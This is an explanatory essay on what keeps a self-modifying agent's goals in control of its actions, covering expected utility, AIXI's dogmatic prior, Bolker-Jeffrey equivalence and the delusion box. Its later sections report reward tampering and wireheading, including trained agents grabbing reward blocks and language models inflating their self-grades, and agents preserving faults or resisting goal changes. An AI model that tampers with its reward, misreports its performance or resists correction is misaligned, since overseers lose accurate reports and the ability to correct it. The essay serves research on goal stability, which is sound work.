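# What keeps a self-modifying agent's goals in control of its actions

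## Why protecting the utility function is not enough

A self-modifying agent can change the program it runs on, including the parts that form its beliefs, rate outcomes and choose actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in an entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital that preventing the agent from changing its goal code may do nothing to keep its original goals in control of its behaviour. The agent can stop acting on that code even if every line stays as the programmers wrote it.

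### From utilities to motor output

The usual model of a goal-directed agent comes from economics. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, said that a rational agent needs a utility function, which encodes its preferences, and a probability distribution, which encodes its beliefs. He stressed that the agent stores the two separately and uses them in very different ways. Because they are separate, one can be held fixed while the other drifts.

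Between seeing and doing, such an agent goes through a chain of steps. It takes in observations and updates its belief distribution, the probabilities it assigns to what will follow each action it could take. It looks up how good each possible outcome is in its utility representation. It combines the two into a score for each action, compares the scores, and sends the winner out as motor output, the signal that moves an arm or transmits a command. The score is the action's expected utility:

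$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ is an outcome, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to that outcome if it takes the action, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's utility. The sum runs over all the outcomes the agent considers possible. Because each utility is multiplied by a probability, the agent's choice depends on $P$ as well as $U$. It also depends on whatever part of the agent compares the sums for different actions and outputs an action.

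In *Actual effectiveness* (last edited February 2017), Yudkowsky made two demands that correspond to these two points. The first is that anyone who forbids a self-modifying AI to alter its utility representation must also enforce some invariant, a property that holds before and after every self-modification, on the probabilities that multiply the utilities. The second covers everything else in the system that can "directly poke policies on their way to motor output", where a policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. If either demand is not met, the utility function may remain intact but no longer control the agent's actions.

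A small example shows both failures. Suppose an agent runs a machine and has two actions, "make" and "idle". Making has a 0.6 probability of success, and yields a utility of 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Idling always yields 40. The expected utility of "make" is 0.6 × 100 = 60, which is higher than 40, so the agent chooses "make".

If the agent rewrites its forecasting code and the new code puts the chance of success at 0.3, the expected utility of "make" drops to 30 and the agent idles. (The two actions tie at 0.4.) If the old forecasting code is then restored, "make" is worth 60 again, but the agent still idles if a new module after the comparison step discards "make" whenever it wins. The utility table contains the same three numbers, 100, 0 and 40, at every stage.

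Locking an agent's utility table puts no limit on its behaviour if its beliefs can still be changed freely. Suppose the table has at least two unequal entries, and the agent is made to believe that a particular action is certain to lead to the best outcome in the table and that every other action leads to the worst. If the agent maximizes expected utility, it will choose that action, whichever one it is. Setting its beliefs this way for every situation it can meet can therefore produce any policy, including the one its original designers would have feared most, without changing any utilities.

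Freezing the probabilities as well would not work, because an agent that never changes its beliefs never learns. If the machine had worn out, 0.3 would be the right estimate and idling would be the right choice. The rewrite is a fault because the machine still works 60% of the time, so the agent, by its own table, gives up 20 units of expected utility each time it idles. The invariant therefore has to govern how the probabilities respond to evidence, which is much harder to specify than "do not edit this file". The veto module raises a similar difficulty. Designers might rightly install one as a safety filter or an off switch, but while it operates, the utility function no longer determines what the agent does, and nobody can predict the agent's conduct by reading its goals.

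### Stored goals and effective goals

An agent can keep its stored goal intact and still stop acting on it. A checksum can verify that the stored goal is unchanged, but testing whether it still controls the agent's actions requires asking what the agent would do if its utilities were different. A goal is causally effective if changing the utility representation would change what the agent does in the way the new content implies. For example, if someone raised the value of idling from 40 to 70, an agent with a causally effective goal would switch from making to idling.

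The three versions of the make/idle agent get different results on this test. The last column gives the utility that a successful "make" would need for the agent to choose it.

| Version of the agent | Worth of "make" | Worth of "idle" | Motor output | Success must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | make | about 67 |
| Probability lowered to 0.3 | 30 | 40 | idle | about 133 |
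| Probability restored, veto added | 60 | 40 | idle | no value is enough |

With the veto in place, the goal no longer affects this decision at all, and the agent would idle even if success were worth a million. For the agent with the lowered probability, the utilities still matter, since doubling the value of success to 200 would make it start making again. But for every value between about 67 and 133, it idles even though making would serve its goal better at the machine's true success rate. Effectiveness therefore comes in degrees, and an agent that switches from idling to making at the wrong value would still pass a test that only checked whether behaviour responds to the utilities.

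One can also hold the utilities fixed and vary the world. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal causal definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The definition was intended for finding agents in data, but it is useful here too. Suppose the machine improved until it succeeded every time, and the agent could observe this. An agent whose estimate is stuck at 0.3 would still idle, and so would the vetoed agent. Varying the world therefore exposes the stuck belief more clearly than varying the utilities does, and it seems sensible to run both tests on any agent whose goals are supposed to be in control.

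Omohundro expected self-improving systems to replicate their utility functions and lock the copies in safe places. These copies are a good defence against damage to the stored goal, but they don't protect against a bad forecast or a veto, because both leave the original intact and so give the agent no reason to consult a backup.

### Why a ban should be unnecessary

In a footnote to his entry, Yudkowsky wrote that a ban on modifying the utility function should not be necessary "unless something weird is going on". The reason is that a capable agent already has a motive to leave its goals unchanged.

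Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment about Gandhi to argue, roughly, that minds advanced enough to modify themselves precisely will tend to keep the motivations they started with. If Gandhi were offered a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would foresee that taking it would lead him to kill. He would judge that future by his current values and refuse the pill. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent that always outputs the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. A rewrite that removed its interest in paperclips would lead to fewer of them, so the agent does not choose it. An agent with almost any final goal has the same reason to protect its utility representation and to build only successors with similar utilities.

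Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who worked on self-improving systems, had reached this conclusion through economic reasoning. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as explicit utility functions and that almost all of them would then protect those functions from modification. His usual example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he expected the robot to resist a change to its utility function that would make it also play checkers, because it would then play less chess. The stakes are high for the agent because the benefits of better algorithms and the damage from a subtle error in its goals both last for the rest of its existence.

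If that is right, a ban is unnecessary for agents that work properly, and there is reason to doubt that it would stop the others. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) judged attempts to stop a system from modifying itself close to hopeless. A system barred from editing its own source code could build proxy agents to run the forbidden computations, or write an interpreted layer on top of its basic code and make all its changes there. The second method is a practical form of Yudkowsky's worry, because the protected section stays constant while the behaviour comes from somewhere else.

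What might "something weird" be? Omohundro listed three exceptions in the same lecture:

- An agent's utility function could refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. Such an agent does best by altering what is stored.
- The utility function could take up so much memory that deleting parts the agent never expects to use would pay.
- In a conflict, an agent could add a taste for costly retaliation to its utilities and show the result to its opponent, who would then have reason to leave it alone. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman.

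He later added cases of duress, such as a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, or a defeated military system that prefers altered goals to destruction. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a similar scenario in which a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. Whether to comply may depend on which theory of rational choice the captive follows. In all of these bargains, the agent gives up its old goal because its current utilities favour doing so, which means the old goal is still causally effective at the moment of the switch.

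An agent can also sometimes do better by changing how it chooses actions while leaving its utility function unchanged. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) notes that a rational agent nearly always gets better outcomes than an irrational one, except when others know it is rational and treat it worse for that reason. Such an agent could have a motive to damage its own action selection, and a ban that covered only changes to the utility function would not prevent this.

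*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, raises a more basic objection. It argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality tells an agent to take the means to the ends it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has that end, so it is not failing to pursue anything, and there is no moment at which dropping the goal was an error. This may well be correct about what rationality forbids, but it does less to weaken the Gandhi argument, which is a prediction about how a mechanism behaves. Before the change, the agent scores the option "drop this goal" with its current utilities, and that option usually scores lower than keeping the goal. A system that selects actions by that score will therefore usually keep its goal, even if abandoning it would not be irrational. The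 prediction does not cover the many possible systems that choose actions in some other way.

Gandhi's refusal of the pill depends on the mechanism that links his values to his actions. He forecasts the pill's effect correctly, evaluates the forecast with his present values, and acts on the evaluation. The same links run from utility to motor output in the make/idle agent. If Gandhi believed the pill was a vitamin, he would swallow it. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) includes the need for correct forecasting in its version of the argument, which says most utility functions should be stable "provided that the AI can correctly project the result of its own self-modifications". The argument also has a formal version, which depends on whether the agent judges its future with its current utility function.

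The motive, however, covers more than the utility function. Gandhi would also refuse a pill that left his values alone but convinced him that stabbing people cures them, because he can foresee the stabbings. An agent that understands itself has the same reason to protect its forecasting and its action selection. The footnote and the main text of Yudkowsky's entry are therefore consistent. An agent whose utilities, forecasting and action selection all work will protect all three, so no ban is needed. If one of them has already failed, a ban on editing the utilities protects a part that may not have been in danger.

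Arbital distinguishes between wanting stable preferences and having them. An agent will want them if it chooses actions by their consequences and understands, in broad terms, how its code affects the world. Having them also takes skill at self-modification, possibly a great deal of it. A less advanced agent might be willing to make a safe improvement but unable to tell which of the rewrites it knows how to perform would leave its preferences intact.

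The more times an agent rewrites itself, the more reliable each rewrite must be. Yudkowsky and colleagues supposed that an AI might have to make a million code changes in succession without any of them having catastrophic effects. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals or some other link in the chain, the agent would get through all of them unharmed only about 37% of the time. At one in a billion, it would succeed about 99.9% of the time. An agent that cannot reach that reliability could still keep its preferences by being cautious enough not to modify itself at all, but it would then miss out on the improvements.

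## Changed beliefs with unchanged goals: AIXI and the dogmatic prior

Someone who controls an agent's beliefs can make it take any action without touching its utilities, and doesn't need to make the agent certain of anything to do so. Suppose an engineer wants the agent to choose $a^*$. She picks two outcomes with $U(x) > U(y)$ and makes the agent believe that $a^*$ leads to $x$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to $y$, while every other action leads to $x$ with some smaller probability $q$ and otherwise to $y$. For any other action $a$,

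$$EU(a^*) - EU(a) = (p - q)\,(U(x) - U(y)) > 0,$$

so $a^*$ is the unique best choice. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 are enough.

### When beliefs cannot make an action best

The engineer has less power if the agent is uncertain only about states of the world that its actions cannot influence. She can then set the probability of each state, but it must be the same for every action.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses a prisoners' dilemma in which a player faces her twin. If the twin acts nice, the player gets 5 for acting nice and 7 for acting nasty. If the twin acts nasty, the player gets 0 for acting nice and 1 for acting nasty. Suppose the twin acts nice with probability $q$ whatever the player does. Acting nice is then worth $5q$ and acting nasty is worth $1 + 6q$, which is more for every $q$, so no belief about how likely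 the twin is to act nice can make acting nice the better choice.

An agent may also have an action it would not choose under any beliefs, even though no single alternative is better in every state. Suppose it can choose a bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, a second bet that pays the reverse, or a sure payment of 4. Neither bet beats the sure payment in both states, but picking between the bets with equal probability pays 5 on average in each state. Whatever the probability of heads, the expected utilities of the two bets average 5, so at least one bet is worth 5 or more and the sure payment is never best. If the sure payment were 6, the agent would choose it whenever its probability of heads was between 0.4 and 0.6.

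The same averaging argument works in general. If another action, or a random mixture of other actions, pays strictly more than an action in every state, no probabilities can make that action best. The converse also holds when there are finitely many actions and states: if nothing beats the action in every state, some probabilities make it best or tie it for best. (The payoffs of all the mixtures form a convex set. A plane separates that set from the points that beat the action everywhere, and the slope of the plane gives the probabilities.)

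This limit depends on the agent believing that its actions and the states are independent. Suppose the player thinks there is a 0.9 probability that her twin will do whatever she does, whichever way she acts. Acting nice is then worth 4.5 and acting nasty 1.6. Broome thinks that using such reasoning to make a decision confuses evidence with cause. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defends it for idealized agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and for which cooperating with an exact copy is rational. Whether dominance constrains an agent therefore depends on how the agent models itself, which a rewrite could also change.

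Dominance also rules out very little when an agent is uncertain how the world responds to actions, because for almost any action there is a possible world that rewards it and punishes the alternatives. Experience might constrain the agent instead, since acting should soon correct false beliefs about what actions lead to. Researchers have worked out how far this is true for an agent called AIXI.

### AIXI and its prior

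AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can run it exactly. At each step it chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its fixed goal is to maximize the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards discounted so that the total stays finite. The value of a policy, written $V$, is this expected total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

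AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It starts with a universal prior, which gives every computable environment $\nu$ a positive weight $w_\nu$, with weights that sum to at most 1. Combining the predictions of all the environments in proportion to their weights gives a mixture:

$$\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu$$

As observations come in, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them well. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in the mixture.

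The weights usually favour simple environments, falling exponentially with the length of the shortest program that generates each one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

Program length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect the programming language. For pure prediction this choice matters little, because switching machines changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. They also showed that dominance cannot rank policies across all computable environments, because no policy does at least as well as another in every environment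 and better in some. For any two policies that choose different actions at some point, there is an environment that leads up to that point and then gives the first policy a reward of 1 forever and the second a reward of 0 forever.

### How the dogmatic prior works

In Theorem 7, Leike and Hutter build a new environment $\nu$ from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, a small positive number $\varepsilon$, and any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$. After the first action that departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

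They then combine the two into a new mixture:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

For $\varepsilon$ below 1, the weights add up to less than 1, which the definition permits. The $\xi$ term gives every computable environment a positive weight, so $\xi'$ is also a universal mixture.

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and has seen history $h$. Because $\nu$ copies $\xi$ along this path, both assign $h$ the same probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative weights. The hell environment has weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the ordinary mixture has weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ at the first step and after a million steps. The agent may learn a lot about its surroundings in that time, but nothing it observes is evidence about what would happen if it deviated from $\pi$.

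At each step the agent compares two kinds of action. Continuing with $\pi$ is worth $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, the value that the ordinary mixture gives to the policy, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ agree about it. Deviating is worth 0 if $\nu$ is the true environment and at most 1 according to $\xi$, so its expected value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

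Whenever $V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is therefore the only optimal one.

For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1 and let $\pi$ have value 0.3. Suppose another action would bring full reward forever, for a true value of 1. Even if the ordinary mixture assigned it that value, the agent would value the action at 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and would stay with $\pi$. If the agent tried the other action once and received any reward other than 0, that would refute the hell environment. Its weight would drop to zero, and the agent would go on as an ordinary AIXI. But the agent wouldn't try the action, because it expects less reward from doing so than from following $\pi$.

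The condition on $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ limits the result. If the agent expects almost no further reward from following $\pi$, it has little to lose and may deviate from $\pi$. This limit disappears for an agent with a finite lifetime. If AIXI counts only the reward from its first $m$ steps, it can meet only finitely many histories in that time. The ordinary mixture gives $\pi$ a positive value after each of them, so one can choose $\varepsilon$ smaller than the lowest of these values. This gives Corollary 9, which states that for any policy, there is a universal prior that makes it the only optimal policy for the agent's whole life.

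A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right. It will earn an average of 1/3 per step indefinitely, while guessing randomly would earn 1/2. In a casino with several slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI at any machine that pays something on average.

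Leike and Hutter's other bad prior, the indifference prior, removes the goal's influence altogether. It also applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. If there are two possible actions at each step, the modified machine scrambles the agent's actions with a secret string of $m$ bits before passing them to the environment. The prior treats all such strings as equally likely, so whatever the agent does, the environment receives what amounts to random actions. Every policy then has the same expected value, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties, which its definition leaves open because it normally doesn't matter.

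Both priors look contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. The indifference prior needs a machine on which every program is longer than $m$ bits, and it stops working if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss because, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, translating a program from the ordinary machine to the dogmatic one takes at most four extra bits. Translating in the other direction requires a description of $\pi$, which is short if $\pi$ is simple. One could require short translations both to and from a reference machine, but the result would depend on the reference machine, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to choose one.

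### If the agent can edit its own prior

In the theorem, someone outside the agent chooses its prior before its first action. AIXI cannot modify itself, and Leike and Hutter did not claim that any agent would drift into dogmatism. Applying their result to a self-modifying agent requires asking how that agent would rate a change of prior.

An agent with ordinary beliefs would normally refuse the dogmatic prior for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. It would foresee that the edit would tie it to $\pi$, and by its current beliefs a future tied to $\pi$ is worth less than one in which it can choose freely. (If $\pi$ already happened to be the best policy, the edit would cost nothing.)

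An agent might still end up with a dogmatic prior by accident, perhaps through a bug in a rewrite of its forecasting code. It would then have a reason to keep the new prior, because restoring the old one would eventually lead it to depart from $\pi$, and it would now be almost certain that such a departure leads to hell. If the departure would come soon, the damaged agent in the example above would value the repair at about 0.09 and reject it. Its reward function would be unchanged, and it would preserve the fault from the same motive that normally keeps an agent's goals stable.

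### Different beliefs and utilities, same preferences

Yudkowsky asked for an invariant on the probabilities that multiply the utilities. A rule that covered only the probabilities would constrain the wrong thing, because an agent can change its probabilities, make offsetting changes to its utilities, and keep exactly the same preferences.

This result comes from a decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed and the mathematician Ethan Bolker put on an axiomatic footing. Jeffrey's agent has preferences among propositions, including propositions about its own actions, so it assigns probabilities to its own choices as well. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, restated a theorem about when two pairs of probabilities and utilities represent the same preferences. Let $v(A) = P(A)\,U(A)$ be the product of a proposition's probability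 and its utility. The pairs are equivalent exactly when

$$v' = a v + b P, \qquad P' = c v + d P,$$

where the constants satisfy $ad - bc > 0$, keep every probability positive and keep the total probability at 1. The new utility is

$$U' = \frac{aU + b}{cU + d}.$$

If $c$ is zero, the probabilities stay the same and only the zero point and unit of the utilities change, as when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Otherwise, the probabilities change as well.

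Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, pictures this geometrically in *Probability is real and value is complex*. He draws each event as an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose height is its probability times its utility, so the arrow's slope is the utility. Rotating the diagram changes the events' probabilities and utilities but keeps the arrows in the same order by angle, which preserves the preferences.

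In Demski's example, a traveller can take a left or a right path and is in one of two equally probable worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp worth −0.5 and the right path to a village worth 0.5. The table adds the option of staying put, worth 0, and replaces Demski's 30-degree rotation with a milder transformation, in which $a = d = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = -0.5$.

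| Event | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.20 | −1 | 0.30 | −0.67 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.20 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.4 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Stay put | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

With the old numbers, going left is worth 0.25, staying is worth 0 and going right is worth −0.25. With the new ones, the values are about 0.29, 0 and −0.22. The order is the same, but the beliefs are quite different. At first, the probability of Left World is the same whichever path the traveller chooses. After the change, it is about 0.29 if the traveller goes left and 0.67 if it goes right.

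If a designer locks the old utilities and a rewrite installs only the new probabilities, going left is worth (0.10 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.5)/0.35, or about −0.07, and the traveller stays put. The lock permits this edit, which changes what the traveller does, but would have blocked the harmless edit that changes probabilities and utilities together. An invariant meant to preserve the agent's preferences therefore has to constrain the combination of probabilities and utilities.

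Vladimir Nesov noticed this interchangeability in 2009, in a post called *Bayesian utility*, and concluded that an agent's prior is part of its preferences. The dogmatic prior is a good example. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ again, an agent with the ordinary prior, but with a reward function that cuts every reward to one eleventh of its size after the first departure from $\pi$, would make exactly the same choices as dogmatic AIXI. (This isn't one of Bolker's transformations, but it trades belief against utility in a similar way.) From the choices alone, an observer could not tell a false belief in hell from a strong preference for obeying $\pi$.

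Demski's further suggestion that probability and utility are "meaningless in isolation" seems too strong. One reader of his post preferred the physicist E. T. Jaynes's approach, which derives probabilities from consistency conditions on beliefs before considering preferences. The theorem also has an exception. If the utilities are unbounded both above and below, only one set of probabilities fits the preferences. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions that the probabilities can also be determined by taking the agent's judgements about which of two propositions is more probable as basic data alongside its preferences. The traveller's two sets of beliefs would differ on this test, since the five events start out equally probable and end up unequally probable.

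Leonard Savage's older theory, which keeps states separate from actions, gives a unique set of probabilities. But *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that this uniqueness depends on assuming that an outcome's utility is the same in every state, an assumption no observed choice can confirm. Without it, infinitely many priors fit the same preferences. A designer with access to the code can at least see which probabilities and utilities the agent stores, but she still has to check any edit by its effect on both together.

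### Which constraints on belief would help

Coherence is an obvious candidate for the invariant. It requires that the agent's probabilities obey the probability axioms and that its choices maximize expected utility. Dogmatic AIXI meets this requirement and the stronger one of never giving zero probability to a computable environment.

Banning hypotheses about permanent ruin would prevent their legitimate uses. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses them as a safety device. Its agent has a prior so broad that it can never rule out an unprecedented event that brings the lowest possible reward from then on. This makes the agent wary of novel situations, in which it can hand control to a mentor. (Priors this broad also include hypotheses that contain other agents, which creates separate problems.) Fearing permanent ruin can be sensible when the agent has never been in a situation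 like the present one, but dogmatic AIXI fears it for every departure from an arbitrary policy.

Comparing a dogmatic agent's predictions with events would not expose the problem, because its serious errors all concern actions it never takes. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it follows that policy, so a dogmatic agent that earns 0.3 will come to expect 0.3.

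A rule that beliefs may change only through evidence, by Bayes' rule, would do more. Dogmatic AIXI obeys this rule too, and if it starts with the bad prior the rule keeps it there. For an agent that starts with the ordinary mixture, however, the rule would prohibit the harmful edit. The ordinary mixture already contains the hell environment with some tiny weight, and nothing the agent sees while following $\pi$ can increase it. A jump from that weight to 10/11 could only come from tampering or error. The rule therefore protects a good prior against later rewrites, but it gives no help in finding one. It would also stand in the way of improvements, since replacing a crude forecasting method with a better one is not an update on an observation. (Small, bounded errors in the probabilities are a milder problem than a dogmatic prior.)

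Dogmatic AIXI lacks exploration. AIXI explores when it expects the information to be worth the reward it might lose, but the dogmatic prior makes that loss look enormous. One remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, about one draw in eleven would come from the ordinary mixture, and the chance of drawing the hell environment fifty times in a row is under 1%. Once the agent drew an environment whose best policy departs from $\pi$, it would depart from $\pi$ too, and a single positive reward would then refute the hell hypothesis.

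Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the value Thompson sampling achieves converges to that of the optimal policy. If the environment also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, the agent's average loss per step compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. Convergence is less reassuring without recoverability, because an agent can explore its way into a trap, a part of the environment that it can never leave, and then behave optimally there for very little reward. For example, if the hell hypothesis were true, Thompson sampling would lead the agent into hell. BayesExp, another exploring agent, has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

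The agent in *Golden Handcuffs* explores by letting its mentor act. The expected number of exploratory steps in the first $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\log T$, so the mentor's exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time. How well this works depends on the mentor.

Thompson sampling also changes how the agent selects actions, since it sometimes takes one that has lower expected utility under the agent's full beliefs. If a self-modifying agent explored this way but chose its rewrites by expected utility, a dogmatic prior would lead it to expect ruin from its next exploratory step, so it would have a strong reason to delete the exploration rule before the rule could correct its beliefs.

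## What the utility function is told: the delusion box and changes of world model

An agent with a dogmatic prior acts badly because it believes something false. An agent whose forecasts are all accurate can also go wrong if it controls the information its utility function evaluates. A utility function rates something inside the agent, either sensor readings or a model built from them, because it cannot take the world itself as input. The agent's actions can affect both the readings and the model.

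### The delusion box

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one may notice that it can alter its sensors so that they always report 1. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate an electrode in their brains' pleasure centres.

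Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), represented all such tricks by an imaginary device, the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the environment sends out an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent supplies a small program $d_t$ as part of its action. What the agent then sees is

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The box starts with a program that passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs whatever it likes.

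Ring and Orseau considered four agents modelled on AIXI. The reinforcement-learning agent reads its reward from its observations, so it programs the delusion box to show a reward of 1 forever. The goal-seeking agent achieves its goal when it receives certain observations, and it uses the box because that is quicker than getting them from the environment. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it gains utility by ruling out possible environments and can't learn about the real one from observations it produced itself.

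It is easy to calculate when the reinforcement-learning agent gives in. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Honest work is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

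$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work yields 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. At $p = 0.7$, the box is worth at least 0.7 and honest work at most 0.65. Raising the yield of honest work to 0.9 moves the threshold to about 0.91, but this only delays the agent's choice of the box, because the agent can test the box until it is almost certain that it works.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less convincing that the box exists, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking the evidence takes three, the box is worth at least $p/8$ and honesty at most 1/1024. The agent will cheat if it thinks the chance that the box exists, $p$, is more than 1 in 128.

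A deluded agent may still act in the world. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only its reward and can still observe everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents stop observing the real environment. If the environment can also change the agent's code, the agent has a reason to protect it. Ring and Orseau argued, for a simplified case, that the best reinforcement-learning agent would then behave exactly like an agent whose only aim was to keep its code intact.

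Whether the chess agent's goal is still causally effective once the agent is in the box depends on what the goal is. If it is a high reading on the reward channel, it is fully effective, because an agent that valued low readings would program the box to show those. If the goal is to win at chess, it no longer has any influence, since the agent would carry on as before even if someone changed the rules of chess.

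### Agents trained on feedback they can alter

Experiments have since produced similar behaviour in trained systems. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated 3D world in which agents collect apples for reward. The simulator stores the reward as the horizontal offset between two blocks, which the agent can pick up. An agent trained to maximize the stored reward went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. A second agent, which learned by imitating a demonstrator, gathered apples and left the blocks alone.

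A third agent, whose ratings from an adviser were also stored in blocks, chose each action to get the highest immediate rating. It mostly gathered apples, but when an apple brought it close enough to a block to affect the next rating, it grabbed the block. An agent that looks only one step ahead can therefore behave well until its next action could tamper with its ratings.

Language models get the same opportunity when developers let them grade their own work. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The runs differed in where the reward came from:

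- In the control condition, the model produced an answer and an external measure of its quality set the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

Africa and Ting proved that if an agent can always secure a reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$, then manipulation is better by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ in every state. This is like a delusion box that is certain to exist. On the summary task, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

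Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries in the selfgrade condition. It was about 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflated grades earned no reward, so controlling the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 and ordinary overconfidence for the rest. Inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews, perhaps because the right answer is clearer. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

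Ring and Orseau's agents foresee what the delusion box will do for them. The language models didn't need foresight, because their training method strengthens whatever outputs came before a high reward, and a high grade always came before one. The experiment is good evidence that this training method damages the intended goal, but weaker evidence that a model would plan to tamper. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect the reward, for example to influence whether people deploy them.

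### Utility computed from a model

A knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box, but people usually want agents to pursue other goals. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looked for a solution that would work for those goals, and took human motivation as his guide. He cared about his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. His mental model placed them in the kitchen, resting, so he judged that they were happy, and blocking his view of them would not have made them happier.

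His definition has two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations, choosing the most probable candidate:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of model $q$, which is higher for shorter models. The agent then computes utility from the states of the model, including hidden ones:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

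Each $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, and the sum weights its utility by its probability.

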